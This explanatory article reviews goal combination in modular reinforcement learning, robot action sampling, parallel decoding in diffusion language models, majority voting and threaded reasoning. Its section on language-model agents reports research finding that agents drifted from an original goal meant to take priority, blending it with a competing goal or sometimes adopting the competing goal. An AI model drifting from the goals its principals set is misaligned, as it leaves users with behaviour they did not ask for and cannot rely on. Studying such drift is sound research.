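*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a choice between pursuing one of two goals and staying put. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. Going left earns 10 for goal A and ends the episode, and going right does the same for goal B. Staying earns nothing but leaves the choice open.

If part A assumes the system will go left next time, it calculates the value of staying as 0.9 × 10 = 9. Part B makes the same calculation, assuming the system will go right.

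| Action | Value for A | Value for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay, if each part assumes its own choice comes next | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Stay, if both parts assume the system goes left next | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Staying has the highest total, 18, so the system stays. The same calculation gives the same result at the next step, so the system waits forever. The total includes both rewards, although the system can collect only one.

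The system waits if $\gamma(r_A+r_B)$ is greater than the larger reward, even when left and right aren't tied. If goal A were worth 12, for example, staying would still score highest, at 19.8, so breaking ties at random wouldn't help.

The problem disappears if each part estimates value from what the whole system will actually do. If the system would go left after waiting, staying is worth 9 to A and nothing to B. If it would toss a coin, staying is worth 4.5 to each. Waiting longer is worth less, so staying scores at most 9 in total and the system acts immediately.

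Two standard learning algorithms differ in just this way. When a part has received a reward and reached a new situation $s'$, it adjusts its old estimate towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

When an agent is made of parts that learn separately, Q-learning updates each part as if that part's own best action came next, while Sarsa uses the action the whole agent took. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent learns an optimal policy if its parts use Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they use Q-learning.

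The agent can get stuck even without an action for staying put. Laroche and colleagues describe a maze in which three fruits, worth 1 point each, lie two steps away in three directions, with a wall in the fourth. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. If each part assumes that the agent will head for its own fruit next, the totals are

$$\text{walk into the wall: }3\gamma^2\qquad\text{approach a fruit: }\gamma+2\gamma^3$$

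With a discount of 0.9, these come to 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

The researchers saw this behaviour in a game similar to Pac-Man. The game had two ghosts and 75 possible fruit positions, and the system had a separate part for each position. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close.

Lowering the discount to 0.4 led to near-optimal play. In the left-right example, it would reduce the value of staying to 8, below 10. But a reward ten steps away would count for only about a ten-thousandth of its value, so small errors can outweigh it. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the low-discount version did worse than one whose parts predicted the whole system's actions, even though the second version's noise had 100 times the variance.

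Predicting the whole system's actions guarantees an optimal policy only if every part has access to the full situation. In the game, each part had access only to the player's position and whether its own fruit was still there. The system still played almost optimally, though this was not guaranteed.

### Goals measured in different units

Adding values also requires the parts to use comparable units. In the left-right example, if goal B's designer awarded 100 points and goal A's designer awarded 10 for something equally important, the system would always go right.

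In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested this with a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf-avoiding part's rewards by ten, an agent that added the parts' Q-values learned to play worse.

No voting rule can fully solve this problem. Simpkins and Isbell cite an earlier proof, based on Arrow's theorem about elections, that with three or more actions no rule can have all of these properties:

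- It works for any set of parts.
- It picks an action that every part prefers.
- Whether it ranks one action above another doesn't depend on what other actions are available.
- Rescaling one part's values doesn't change the result.
- No part always gets its way.

One solution is an arbiter that learns from its own reward for the rabbit's overall success. In each situation, it selects one part and carries out that part's preferred action. This agent did about as well as one that added comparable values, and multiplying one part's rewards by ten did not affect it.

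But someone has to write the overall reward, and so decide how much risk is worth taking for a given amount of food. The arbiter also follows only one part at a time, so it can't choose a compromise that no part ranks highest, like the one in Kaminka's example.

### Sampling a whole sequence of actions

These methods all compare scores for actions. Averaging the actions themselves can fail when good ones are far apart, as with the car and the tree. Many current robot policies instead sample a whole chunk of upcoming actions. One common method is flow matching. As *ACG* (2025) describes it, training mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

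$$A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the robot starts from pure noise, at $\tau=0$, and follows the predicted direction $v$ in small steps of size $\delta$, given its observations *o*:

$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^\tau+\delta\,v(A^\tau,\tau,o)$$

The robot model π0 takes ten such steps, according to *Physical AI* (2026). Different noise can lead to different strategies, but each sample should contain just one strategy.

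Avoiding the average takes several steps. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) point out that when the input is pure noise, the best prediction leads straight to the average of the demonstrated chunks. A single full step would therefore steer the car into the tree. After a small step, however, the unfinished chunk leans slightly left or right, and later predictions can move it further to that side.

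Sampling can still blend competing options. In an obstacle-avoidance task described in *VFP* (2025), ordinary flow matching learned the average of the demonstrated paths. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) explicitly selects one of several types of movement before generating a sequence of actions of that type.

Averaging actions may be a smaller problem than researchers assumed. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the outputs of flow policies built on large pretrained models, performance hardly changed, as others had found for smaller policies. If good action chunks were often far apart, averaging them should have hurt performance more.

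They attribute the weak results of ordinary regression to squared error, which gives too much influence to examples with large errors. They trained a regression network that reduces this influence and still predicts one chunk. On nine simulated tasks, using the best checkpoint from each run, it succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for squared error and 93.8% for a diffusion policy. With a different type of network, it scored 91.9%, slightly below diffusion's 94.3%. These results fit Datres and colleagues' finding that common robot benchmarks contain few real forks.

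### Language-model agents with several objectives

A language-model agent usually receives its goals as text. If a user asks for high profits and low emissions, the prompt rarely specifies how much profit is worth a tonne of carbon, so the model has to work that out. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) argues that a prompt states the user's intent but gives the agent nothing formal to optimise, although this overlooks the rewards that developers often use to train language models.

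An agent may blend its goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers had agents pursue a competing goal for part of a simulation, then classified the goals they stated at the end. In tests that used only this switch, agents that no longer stated the original goal almost always described a hybrid of the two. GPT-4o mini was the only model that ever stated the competing goal instead.

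The stated goals generally matched the agents' behaviour. But the original goal was supposed to take priority, so the hybrids were a failure to keep to it, not a sensible compromise between equal goals. A hybrid goal also doesn't show how much of one goal an agent would give up for the other. In other cases, one goal takes over. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of goal drift in which a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task.

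Alternating between goals can amount to averaging them. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) studied two agents that took turns moving a shared solution one step towards their own objectives. When the objectives were about 6 degrees apart, both agents came close to their objectives. At about 90 degrees, the shared solution settled at a point that favoured neither agent, and the result was similar at 174 degrees.

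For example, if the car's steering moves a tenth of the way towards +1, then a tenth of the way towards −1, and so on, it ends up swinging between about 0.05 and −0.05, which sends the car almost straight at the tree. Letting each goal control the steering for longer would avoid this, because the car could finish passing the tree on one side before the other goal took over. A single agent with both goals might also do better than two separate agents if it planned when to pursue each one.

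Researchers could test how an agent handles competing goals by varying how much it gains from sacrificing one of them. Suppose an agent runs a simulated factory, and researchers gradually raise the profit from each extra tonne of emissions. An agent that trades the goals off should pollute more as the profit rises. One that gives strict priority to limiting emissions shouldn't change its behaviour, and one that alternates should switch between the goals even when the profit stays the same.

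### Goals that act as constraints

Some goals are meant as limits that no gain on another goal can offset. In the game with the ghosts, the agent gained 1 point for each fruit and lost 10 for touching a ghost. Ignoring the discount, it would accept one collision to collect 11 extra fruits. A penalty above 75, the largest possible number of fruits, would rule out any certain collision, but most decisions involve only a risk of collision, which enough fruit could still outweigh.

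If the penalty is 1,000, the agent would accept a risk of up to 0.1% for one fruit, and up to 7.5% for all 75. Under a rule that the risk must stay below 0.1%, however, no number of fruits could justify a higher risk. Large weights also magnify errors. With this penalty, overestimating the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers an action's score as much as losing one fruit.

A weighted sum can also make some reasonable options impossible to choose. In this invented example, a delivery robot has three routes:

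| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 |

Suppose an agent must choose among three routes. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a balanced route scores 4 for each, and the third scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed. If safety has weight *w* and speed has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). One of the extreme routes always totals at least 5, so no weights select the balanced one. Requiring at least 3 points for both safety and speed does select it, because each of the other routes scores 0 on one goal. An agent that maximizes a weighted total can therefore seem to have dropped a goal even though it is weighing both.

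Designers can build limits into the way a system selects its actions. In DAMN, each control program outputs the highest speed its own limit allows, and the arbiter selects the lowest of these, so the vehicle never exceeds any of the limits. This is easy for speed because every limit is a maximum on the same scale.

Strict priorities between long-term goals are harder. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that ordinary Q-decomposition can't handle them directly, and its method transforms the parts' rewards and Q-values so that adding them preserves the order of priority. A simple way to get a similar effect is to exclude every action that falls too far short of the best one for the most important goal:

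$$\text{allowed}(s)=\{a:\;Q_1(s,a)\ge\max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-\varepsilon\}$$

The system then uses the other goals to choose among the remaining actions. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, those goals can only break ties. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives them more influence, so the designer still has to decide how much performance on the main goal the system may give up.

A limit written in a language-model agent's prompt is weaker than this kind of filter because it only makes forbidden actions less likely. Ruling out an action completely requires software that blocks it, whatever the model outputs.

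## Writing several words at the same time

An ordinary language model samples one token per forward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, one after another. Diffusion language models can write several tokens in each pass. This could make them much faster, but each of those tokens comes from a separate prediction, so words that make sense individually may not fit together.

### Filling in blanks

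Like the diffusion policies that control robots, a diffusion language model starts with something meaningless and refines it in steps. Most of these models start with a row of blanks after the prompt. One forward pass produces a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every blank. The software fixes the tokens at some positions, leaves the others blank and runs the model again, repeating until no blanks remain. The prediction at each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, so a word near the end can influence one near the beginning.

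To train such a model, developers take ordinary text, draw a number *t* between 0 and 1, and blank out each token with probability *t*. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, give the quantity that training minimises as

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{blank}}\log p(x_i\mid\text{visible text})\right]$$

Dividing by *t* compensates for the larger number of blanks when *t* is high. The sum scores each blank separately, so training never rewards the model for a good combination of words.

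The simplest decoding rule fixes the same number of tokens in every pass. Another fixes every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, or only the most likely token if none does. Some systems also divide the answer into blocks and complete each block before starting the next. Under all these rules, the system normally doesn't change a token after fixing it.

### Why correct predictions can clash

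*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) uses a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", with one blank for each word. If the two titles are equally likely, a perfect model gives "Harry" and "Star" 50% each at the first blank, and "Potter" and "Wars" 50% each at the second. Software that draws both words in the same pass picks them independently, as the car did with its speed and lane. All four combinations are then equally likely, and half the time the result is "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter".

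Choosing the most likely word at each position separately can still produce words that don't belong together. Suppose the answer is "New York" with probability 0.4, "Mexico City" with 0.3 and "Panama City" with 0.3. The most likely first word is "New" (0.4) and the most likely second word is "City" (0.6), so the model writes "New City", which is not one of the three answers.

The size of this error depends on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

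$$H(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. The smallest possible error from predicting words $y_1,\dots,y_n$ independently is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole phrase:

$$C=\sum_i H(y_i)-H(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

For the two titles, each word has an entropy of 1 bit. The whole title also has an entropy of 1 bit, because there are only two possible titles. The error is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A larger or better-trained model can't reduce it, because the predictions for the separate words are already perfect. Two passes remove it, because once "Harry" is in place, the model can give "Potter" a probability of 1.

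Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, extended this bound to any number of passes. If $S_t$ is the set of tokens fixed in pass *t*, then

$$\text{error}\ge\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[C(S_t\mid\text{prompt},\,S_1,\dots,S_{t-1})\big]$$

The bound is zero if each pass fixes one token. With the best choice of which tokens to fix together, adding passes never increases the bound.

### ParallelBench

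Kang and colleagues worked out the error for simple operations on a list. Copying a list has no error at any speed, because the prompt determines every word. Replacing one random item is harder, because exactly one position must change. Its error still never exceeds about 1.44 bits, however long the list is. Shuffling is the hardest, because no item may appear twice, and its error grows without limit as the list gets longer.

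For example, suppose a model shuffles four names, two per pass. It draws the first two independently from four, so they differ three times out of four. It draws the last two independently from the two names left, so they differ half the time. Even an ideal model produces a valid shuffle in only 3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5% of attempts. With 20 names, still drawn two per pass, the success rate falls to about 18%.

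ParallelBench tests whether this happens in more realistic tasks. Ten of its 17 tasks involve a queue of customers, five involve writing and two are puzzles. Kang and colleagues mainly tested LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. When the model fixed one token per pass, it was almost always right when asked to replace a random customer, but right less than half the time when asked to replace the customer at a given position. When it fixed more tokens per pass, its accuracy dropped quickly on the first task and stayed about the same on the second. Its accuracy at shuffling the queue dropped fastest, from near perfect to zero.

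Writing showed a similar pattern. Grammar was nearly perfect with one token per pass and got worse as the number of tokens rose. The decline was smallest for paraphrasing, because the original text limits the choice of words, and largest for building a sentence from four unrelated words.

Further training on the queue tasks brought the model's accuracy close to 100% on all of them when it wrote one token per pass. When it wrote several tokens per pass, it still replaced a customer at a given position accurately, but it became less accurate at random replacement and shuffling. This is good evidence that the independence error causes the drop in accuracy, because the model had clearly learned the tasks.

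### Choosing which tokens to fix together

A confidence threshold limits these errors in many cases. If three words each have a probability of 95%, the chance that all three most likely words are right is at least 85%, however the words depend on one another. When the model shuffles a list of names, no name passes the threshold at any position until only one is left, so the model correctly slows down to one token per pass.

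But many small uncertainties can add up. If a model has to replace one random name out of 20, it gives the old name a 95% probability at every position. A 90% threshold lets it fill in all 20 positions at once, and it replaces none of the names. Kang and colleagues found that choosing the best threshold for each problem would be much faster than using one threshold throughout, at similar accuracy, but choosing it requires knowing the correct answer.

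A system can look for positions that don't depend on each other instead of judging each position separately. Kim and colleagues' method, DAPD, treats strong attention between two blanks as a sign of dependence. In each pass, it chooses a group of blanks to fill together. It considers the blanks with the strongest links to others first, and adds a blank only if it has no strong link to any already in the group. Once fewer than half the blanks remain, it switches to a confidence threshold.

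Kim and colleagues tested DAPD on LLaDA, using prompts with five unrelated trivia questions. Fixing one token at a time took 256 passes and got 52.6% of the answers right. Using a confidence threshold took 124 passes and got 52.1% right. DAPD had the same accuracy with 66 passes, 3.87 times fewer than the one-token method. The threshold method mostly filled in neighbouring words, working through the questions one by one, while DAPD worked on several at once. The test suits DAPD because the answers to unrelated questions don't depend on each other.

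Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small add-on called DEMASK to predict dependence directly. It estimates how much revealing the word at position *j* would change the prediction at position *i*:

$$D_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{y_j}\left[\tfrac12\sum_{y_i}\big|P(y_i)-P(y_i\mid y_j)\big|\right]$$

In the example with two titles, revealing "Harry" changes the second word from 50–50 to certain, so *D* is 0.5. DEMASK adds high-confidence positions to the group until their total dependence would exceed 0.04, so it would not write these two words at the same time.

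If the estimates are exact, this limit guarantees that parallel sampling can match the model's own joint distribution at least 96% of the time in each pass. The proof assumes that several words together influence another word no more than the sum of their separate influences. This assumption fails for two random digits and the last digit of their sum, where either digit alone gives no information about the result but both together determine it. In Ringel and colleagues' tests, fewer than 6% of cases violated the assumption.

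On Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, DEMASK was 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as the standard method, which writes one token per pass. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 53.3%, compared with 51.8% for the standard method. Simply accepting the two tokens with the highest confidence scores in each pass reduced accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from 53.7% to 31.1%.

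Even if two words are independent, it may be too early to fix one of them. The opening of an essay and the answer to a sum at its end may be independent, but the model should still do the working before it fixes the answer. *DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) therefore starts with the blanks that attend most to text that is already there. When LLaDA fixed one token per pass and treated the whole answer as a single block, it scored 84% with this order on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and 32% when it started with the blanks where it was most confident. The gap is so large partly because confidence-based methods do badly without smaller blocks.

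All these rules reduce the independence error by avoiding bad combinations, but they don't remove it, because every pass still draws its tokens from separate distributions. If the only two blanks left are those for the film title, the safe choice is to fill them in two passes.

### Modelling the words jointly

A model can fix both words of the title in one pass if it outputs probabilities for whole combinations. It can't list them all, because two positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already give 10 billion pairs. A mixture is a compact alternative:

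$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_z w_z\prod_i P_z(y_i)$$

The words are independent within each component *z* of the mixture, but not in the mixture as a whole. For example, if one of two equally weighted components always produces "Harry" and "Potter" and the other always produces "Star" and "Wars", then "Harry Wars" and "Star Potter" have zero probability.

*Learning to Couple* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Codpula, a system that builds a large network of such sums and products on top of a diffusion model. The diffusion model sets the preferences for each word and adjusts the mixture weights to suit the text. Shao and colleagues compared Codpula with other methods on GSM8K, all using the same LLaDA 2.0 model. The table gives accuracy in percent for different numbers of tokens per pass.

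| Method | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 70.3 | 68.6 | 36.7 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary further training | 80.7 | 69.2 | 19.9 | 1.1 |
| Joint layer on an unchanged model | 71.6 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 4.2 |
| Codpula | 81.4 | 75.3 | 57.9 | 12.7 |
| DUS, which spaces out the positions | – | – | 60.3 | 8.5 |
| ReMDM, which revises fixed tokens | 71.0 | 66.6 | 39.0 | 2.4 |
| Tolerator, which revises fixed tokens | 64.4 | 56.2 | 19.9 | 2.8 |

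At two tokens per pass, ordinary further training did almost as well as Codpula, so most of the gain at that setting may come from the training. At eight tokens, ordinary training lowered accuracy, while the joint layer helped even without retraining the model. But DUS, which only changes which tokens the model commits to in the same pass, did slightly better than Codpula at eight tokens. At 16 tokens, Codpula still got 87% of problems wrong. Accuracy may also collapse because the model has fewer passes to work out the answer, and modelling words jointly doesn't add any.

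At matched accuracy, Codpula was 2.95 times as fast as its base model on problems from a 2024 maths competition. On a set of short programming tasks, with Dream as the base model, it was 4.02 times as fast. Part of these speedups came from shorter answers. Codpula removes the independence error only within a fixed-size window, and only as far as its mixtures capture the real dependencies.

*Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Hersche, Menet and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDiLA, another way to model words jointly. The diffusion model predicts every blank, and a small ordinary language model then uses those predictions to write each short block one token at a time. Hersche and colleagues proved that this lowers the smallest achievable error by exactly the part that comes from dependencies within blocks. The error from dependencies between blocks remains, so a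 title that falls across a boundary could still mix words from different titles. The small model also has no direct access to the prompt, so it must infer which words belong together from the predictions and what it has learned about language. With a small model of 0.6 billion parameters and a confidence threshold, CoDiLA kept the original model's accuracy on programming tasks at twice the speed.

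### Soft predictions and revisions

A blank normally carries nothing over from one pass to the next, even if the model had narrowed it down to two words. Kawamura and colleagues replace the blank's input vector with a soft token, which blends the blank's own vector with a weighted average of the leading candidates' vectors. In the next pass, the model can use the fact that "Harry" is a strong candidate for one blank when it predicts "Potter" or "Wars" for the other, before either blank is filled.

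This needed no further training. When Dream fixed four tokens per pass, soft tokens raised its HumanEval score by 14.6 points, to 32.3%. In 70 short prompts like the one with the two titles, soft tokens also moved probability from inconsistent combinations to consistent ones.

The model still chooses the words fixed in each pass independently of each other, so it can avoid mixed titles only by favouring one title. Suppose soft tokens raise "Harry" and "Potter" to 90% each. The chance of a mixed title falls from 50% to 18%, but "Star Wars" now appears only 1% of the time instead of 25%. By the measure used in the bound, the error rises from 1 bit to about 2.5. This is better for a user who wants one correct program but worse for one who wants varied samples.

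Revision methods instead let clashes happen, then blank out suspicious words and try again. In the results above, ReMDM was within about 2 points of standard decoding at every speed, while Tolerator was well below it at every speed except the highest. ReMDM did better on some programming tasks, raising Dream's score on one set from 32.3% to 40.1% at four tokens per pass. Kang and colleagues found no improvement from two revision methods, including ReMDM, on their queue tasks. Revision doesn't change how the model draws tokens within a pass, so it helps only if the system can identify the wrong word and has enough passes left to replace it. Kang and colleagues note that training a model specifically to revise its output has worked better.

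### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding speeds up an ordinary language model without the errors that come from predicting tokens independently. A small, fast model drafts several tokens one after another, and the large model then checks them all in a single forward pass. It can do this because a transformer computes a next-token distribution at every position, although normal generation uses only the last one. If the draft is "Harry Potter", the same pass gives the large model's probabilities for "Harry" and for "Potter" after "Harry".

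Let $q(x)$ be the small model's probability for a drafted token and $p(x)$ the large model's. The software accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If it rejects a token, it also discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to $\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))$. The total probability of producing *x* is then

$$\min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+\max\big(0,\,p(x)-q(x)\big)=p(x)$$

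which is exactly the large model's own probability.

Suppose the small model drafts "Harry" 80% of the time and "Star" 20%, while the large model gives each a probability of 50%. The software accepts a drafted "Harry" with probability 0.5/0.8, so "Harry" appears 50% of the time. The other 30% of the time, the software replaces "Harry" with "Star", which brings "Star" up to 50%. If the small model then drafts "Wars" after "Harry", the software always rejects it because the large model gives it a probability of zero.

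A poor draft therefore costs time but not quality. If each drafted token has an independent chance *a* of acceptance and the draft has *k* tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens, including the replacement or, if the whole draft passes, one extra token. With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is about 3.4. The real speedup is smaller, because drafting also takes time.

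Some researchers have used similar checks on the output of diffusion models. Hersche and colleagues object that checking from left to right gives up many of the advantages of diffusion, such as filling gaps in existing text.

### Diffusion models compared with ordinary ones

The two kinds of model can do well on different tasks. Kang and colleagues tested Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, and several ordinary models on reversing and shuffling queues of 5 to 20 customers. Mercury reversed the queues almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling dropped sharply as the queues grew longer. The ordinary models were better at shuffling than at reversing. Shuffling is easy for a model that writes one name at a time, because the next name can be any it has not yet written.

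Diffusion models may have an advantage when a good answer isn't naturally written from left to right. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models beat ordinary models at Sudoku and other planning problems.

It is less clear whether diffusion models are faster at equal quality. The speedups for DAPD, DEMASK, Codpula and CoDiLA are measured against a slower way of running the same model, not against an ordinary model that uses speculative decoding. Counting passes isn't a fair comparison either, because an ordinary model can store and reuse its results for earlier tokens, while in a diffusion model, fixing one token can change the results at every other position. Working in blocks allows some reuse but makes the writing order more rigid.

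Most of these experiments used open diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although developers have scaled LLaDA 2.0 to 100 billion. Kang and colleagues compared Mercury with ordinary models from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence about how diffusion models compare with the strongest ordinary models of 2026.

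## Splitting reasoning into parallel branches and joining them

A language model can also run whole lines of reasoning, or branches, in parallel. It writes each branch one token at a time, so the words within a branch fit together as usual. The simplest way to get one answer is to have the model attempt the problem in each branch and take the most common answer.

### Majority voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent attempts has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three attempts are:

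$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}=0.346+0.259+0.078\approx 0.68$$

With 101 attempts, the figure would be about 98%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes as the theoretical foundation of majority voting. The effect reverses when attempts are usually wrong. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a vote among five is right 32% of the time, and adding more votes lowers accuracy further.

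The calculation assumes that the model has the same 60% chance on every question. Suppose instead that it always answers 60% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. A majority vote is then no more accurate than a single attempt, because all five attempts fail on the same questions. Voting can correct occasional slips, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that voting can make results worse on hard questions.

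Asking different models helps less than one might expect, because they share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered 98.4% of questions correctly, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

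*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If *N* voters are each right with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the share of correct votes has the variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

By this measure, *N* correlated voters are worth $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent voters. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items.

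Voting also needs answers that match. Two correct solutions to a sum end in the same number, but two good essays or programs are almost never identical, so each would get one vote. Voting on the parts separately can produce an inconsistent plan. Suppose one travel plan includes visits to Ann and Bob and a hotel booking, because seeing both takes two days. A second plan includes only Ann and a third includes only Bob, so neither needs a hotel. A majority vote on each item would select both visits but no hotel. A system can avoid this by choosing one complete answer, but then it needs a way to judge answers, such as running tests on a program.

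### Forking a single attempt

Independent attempts often repeat the same opening steps. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026), the model writes one opening of up to 2,048 tokens, always taking the most likely token. The software then picks a position in that text, discards everything after it, samples 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote.

To pick the position, it averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each point and forks where this average is lowest:

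$$c_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\log p_{ij}$$

Al-Khalili and colleagues describe this as the point where the model is least confident, but with the formula as printed, the lowest average log probability tends to occur where one token dominates. With two candidates at 50% each, the average is −0.69, compared with −2.3 for candidates at 99% and 1%, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number.

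Exactly where the software forks may not affect accuracy much. On 30 competition problems from 2024, a DeepSeek model scored 86% whether the software forked at the lowest average, the highest average or the point of greatest entropy. The table compares forking with 32 full attempts on the 2025 edition of the same competition.

| Model | Accuracy, full attempts | Accuracy, forked | Change in tokens | Change in running time |
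|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 75.6% | −27% | −38% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −14% | −57% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.6% | 66.6% | −7% | −52% |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points here, so the differences in accuracy are small. On a set of 198 science questions, forking raised two models' scores by 1 to 3 points but lowered DeepSeek's from 66.9% to 62.1%. A mistake made before the fork can carry over into all 32 branches, which makes their errors more alike.

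The shared opening can save at most about 1.9 million tokens on 30 problems, but Qwen used about 6 million fewer, so its branches must also have been shorter than ordinary attempts.

Another way to save tokens is to generate attempts one by one and stop once the leading answer is statistically unlikely to be overtaken. In the same experiments, this roughly halved Qwen's token use on the 2024 problems without reducing accuracy. But the attempts no longer run in parallel, so the user may wait longer.

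### Spawning threads and joining them

Voting doesn't shorten the wait for an answer, because every branch solves the whole problem. To save time, the branches have to divide the work. In Lian, Wang and colleagues' *ThreadWeaver* (2026), first released in December 2025, the model itself decides when to do this:

1. **Spawn.** The model reasons as usual until it reaches parts that it can work on separately, then writes a numbered outline of them.
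2. **Run.** The software starts one thread for each item. Every thread can read the text so far, including the outline, but not the other threads.
3. **Join.** When all the threads have finished, the software pastes their text into the main line, and the model continues from there.

To join the threads, the model reads all their results and has to reconcile any disagreement in its next steps, without taking a vote. In one trigonometry problem, one thread looked for an exact solution by algebra while another estimated the answer numerically, and the main line then used the estimate to check the exact result.

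Ordinary models don't write in this format, so Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in three stages. They first had GPT-5 find independent steps in the model's own correct solutions and rewrite them as threads, which gave 959 training examples. Because GPT-5 could see the finished solutions, it sometimes divided the work in ways a model couldn't have foreseen midway. So in the second stage, the newly trained model wrote its own threaded solutions to about 53,000 problems, and the researchers kept 17,491 with a correct answer and a valid format.

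The last stage was reinforcement learning. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a right answer earned

$$1+\min\left(0.5\Big(1-\frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\Big),\;0.2\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens in the whole solution, and $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the number on its longest path, which the model has to write in sequence. A solution of 10,000 tokens with a longest path of 8,000 gets a bonus of 0.1.

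This small bonus could still distort training. A standard algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem by taking each attempt's reward, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the attempts are right, their rewards differ only in the speed bonus, and the division magnifies those differences until speed counts as much as correctness. Removing the division raised accuracy on the 2024 competition problems from 74.8% to 79.9%.

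Across six sets of maths problems, the finished model scored 71.9%, compared with 72.2% for a sequential version trained with similar reinforcement learning. Its longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, while the sequential model averaged 15,100. The average speedup per problem ranged from 1.03 on the 2025 competition to 1.53 on Minerva Math. But much of the gain on Minerva Math came from the threaded model writing less. It wrote 8,400 tokens per problem in total, 7,300 of them on the longest path, while the sequential model wrote 10,600.

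In a timing test on 50 problems, the threaded method averaged 142 seconds on four graphics processors, about 12% less than the 162 seconds ordinary decoding took on one. Threads also sometimes duplicate work because they can't read each other's output. When the model had to count the zeros at the end of 42!, two threads did largely the same calculation.

Commercial developers use parallel reasoning too. Lian and colleagues mention Google's Gemini Deep Think, an advanced version of which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They caution that such systems may not work like ordinary voting, and a high score doesn't show whether the branches vote, divide the work or share their results.

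### Reasoning while an agent waits

Agents can also reason in parallel while they wait for a tool's result. After an agent decides to run a test or search a file, it normally stops reasoning until the result arrives. In Sun, Yang and colleagues' *Second Thought* (2026), the same model uses this time to run four side branches. One checks the assumptions behind the current plan, one recalls earlier instructions, one prepares for likely results, and one looks for alternatives.

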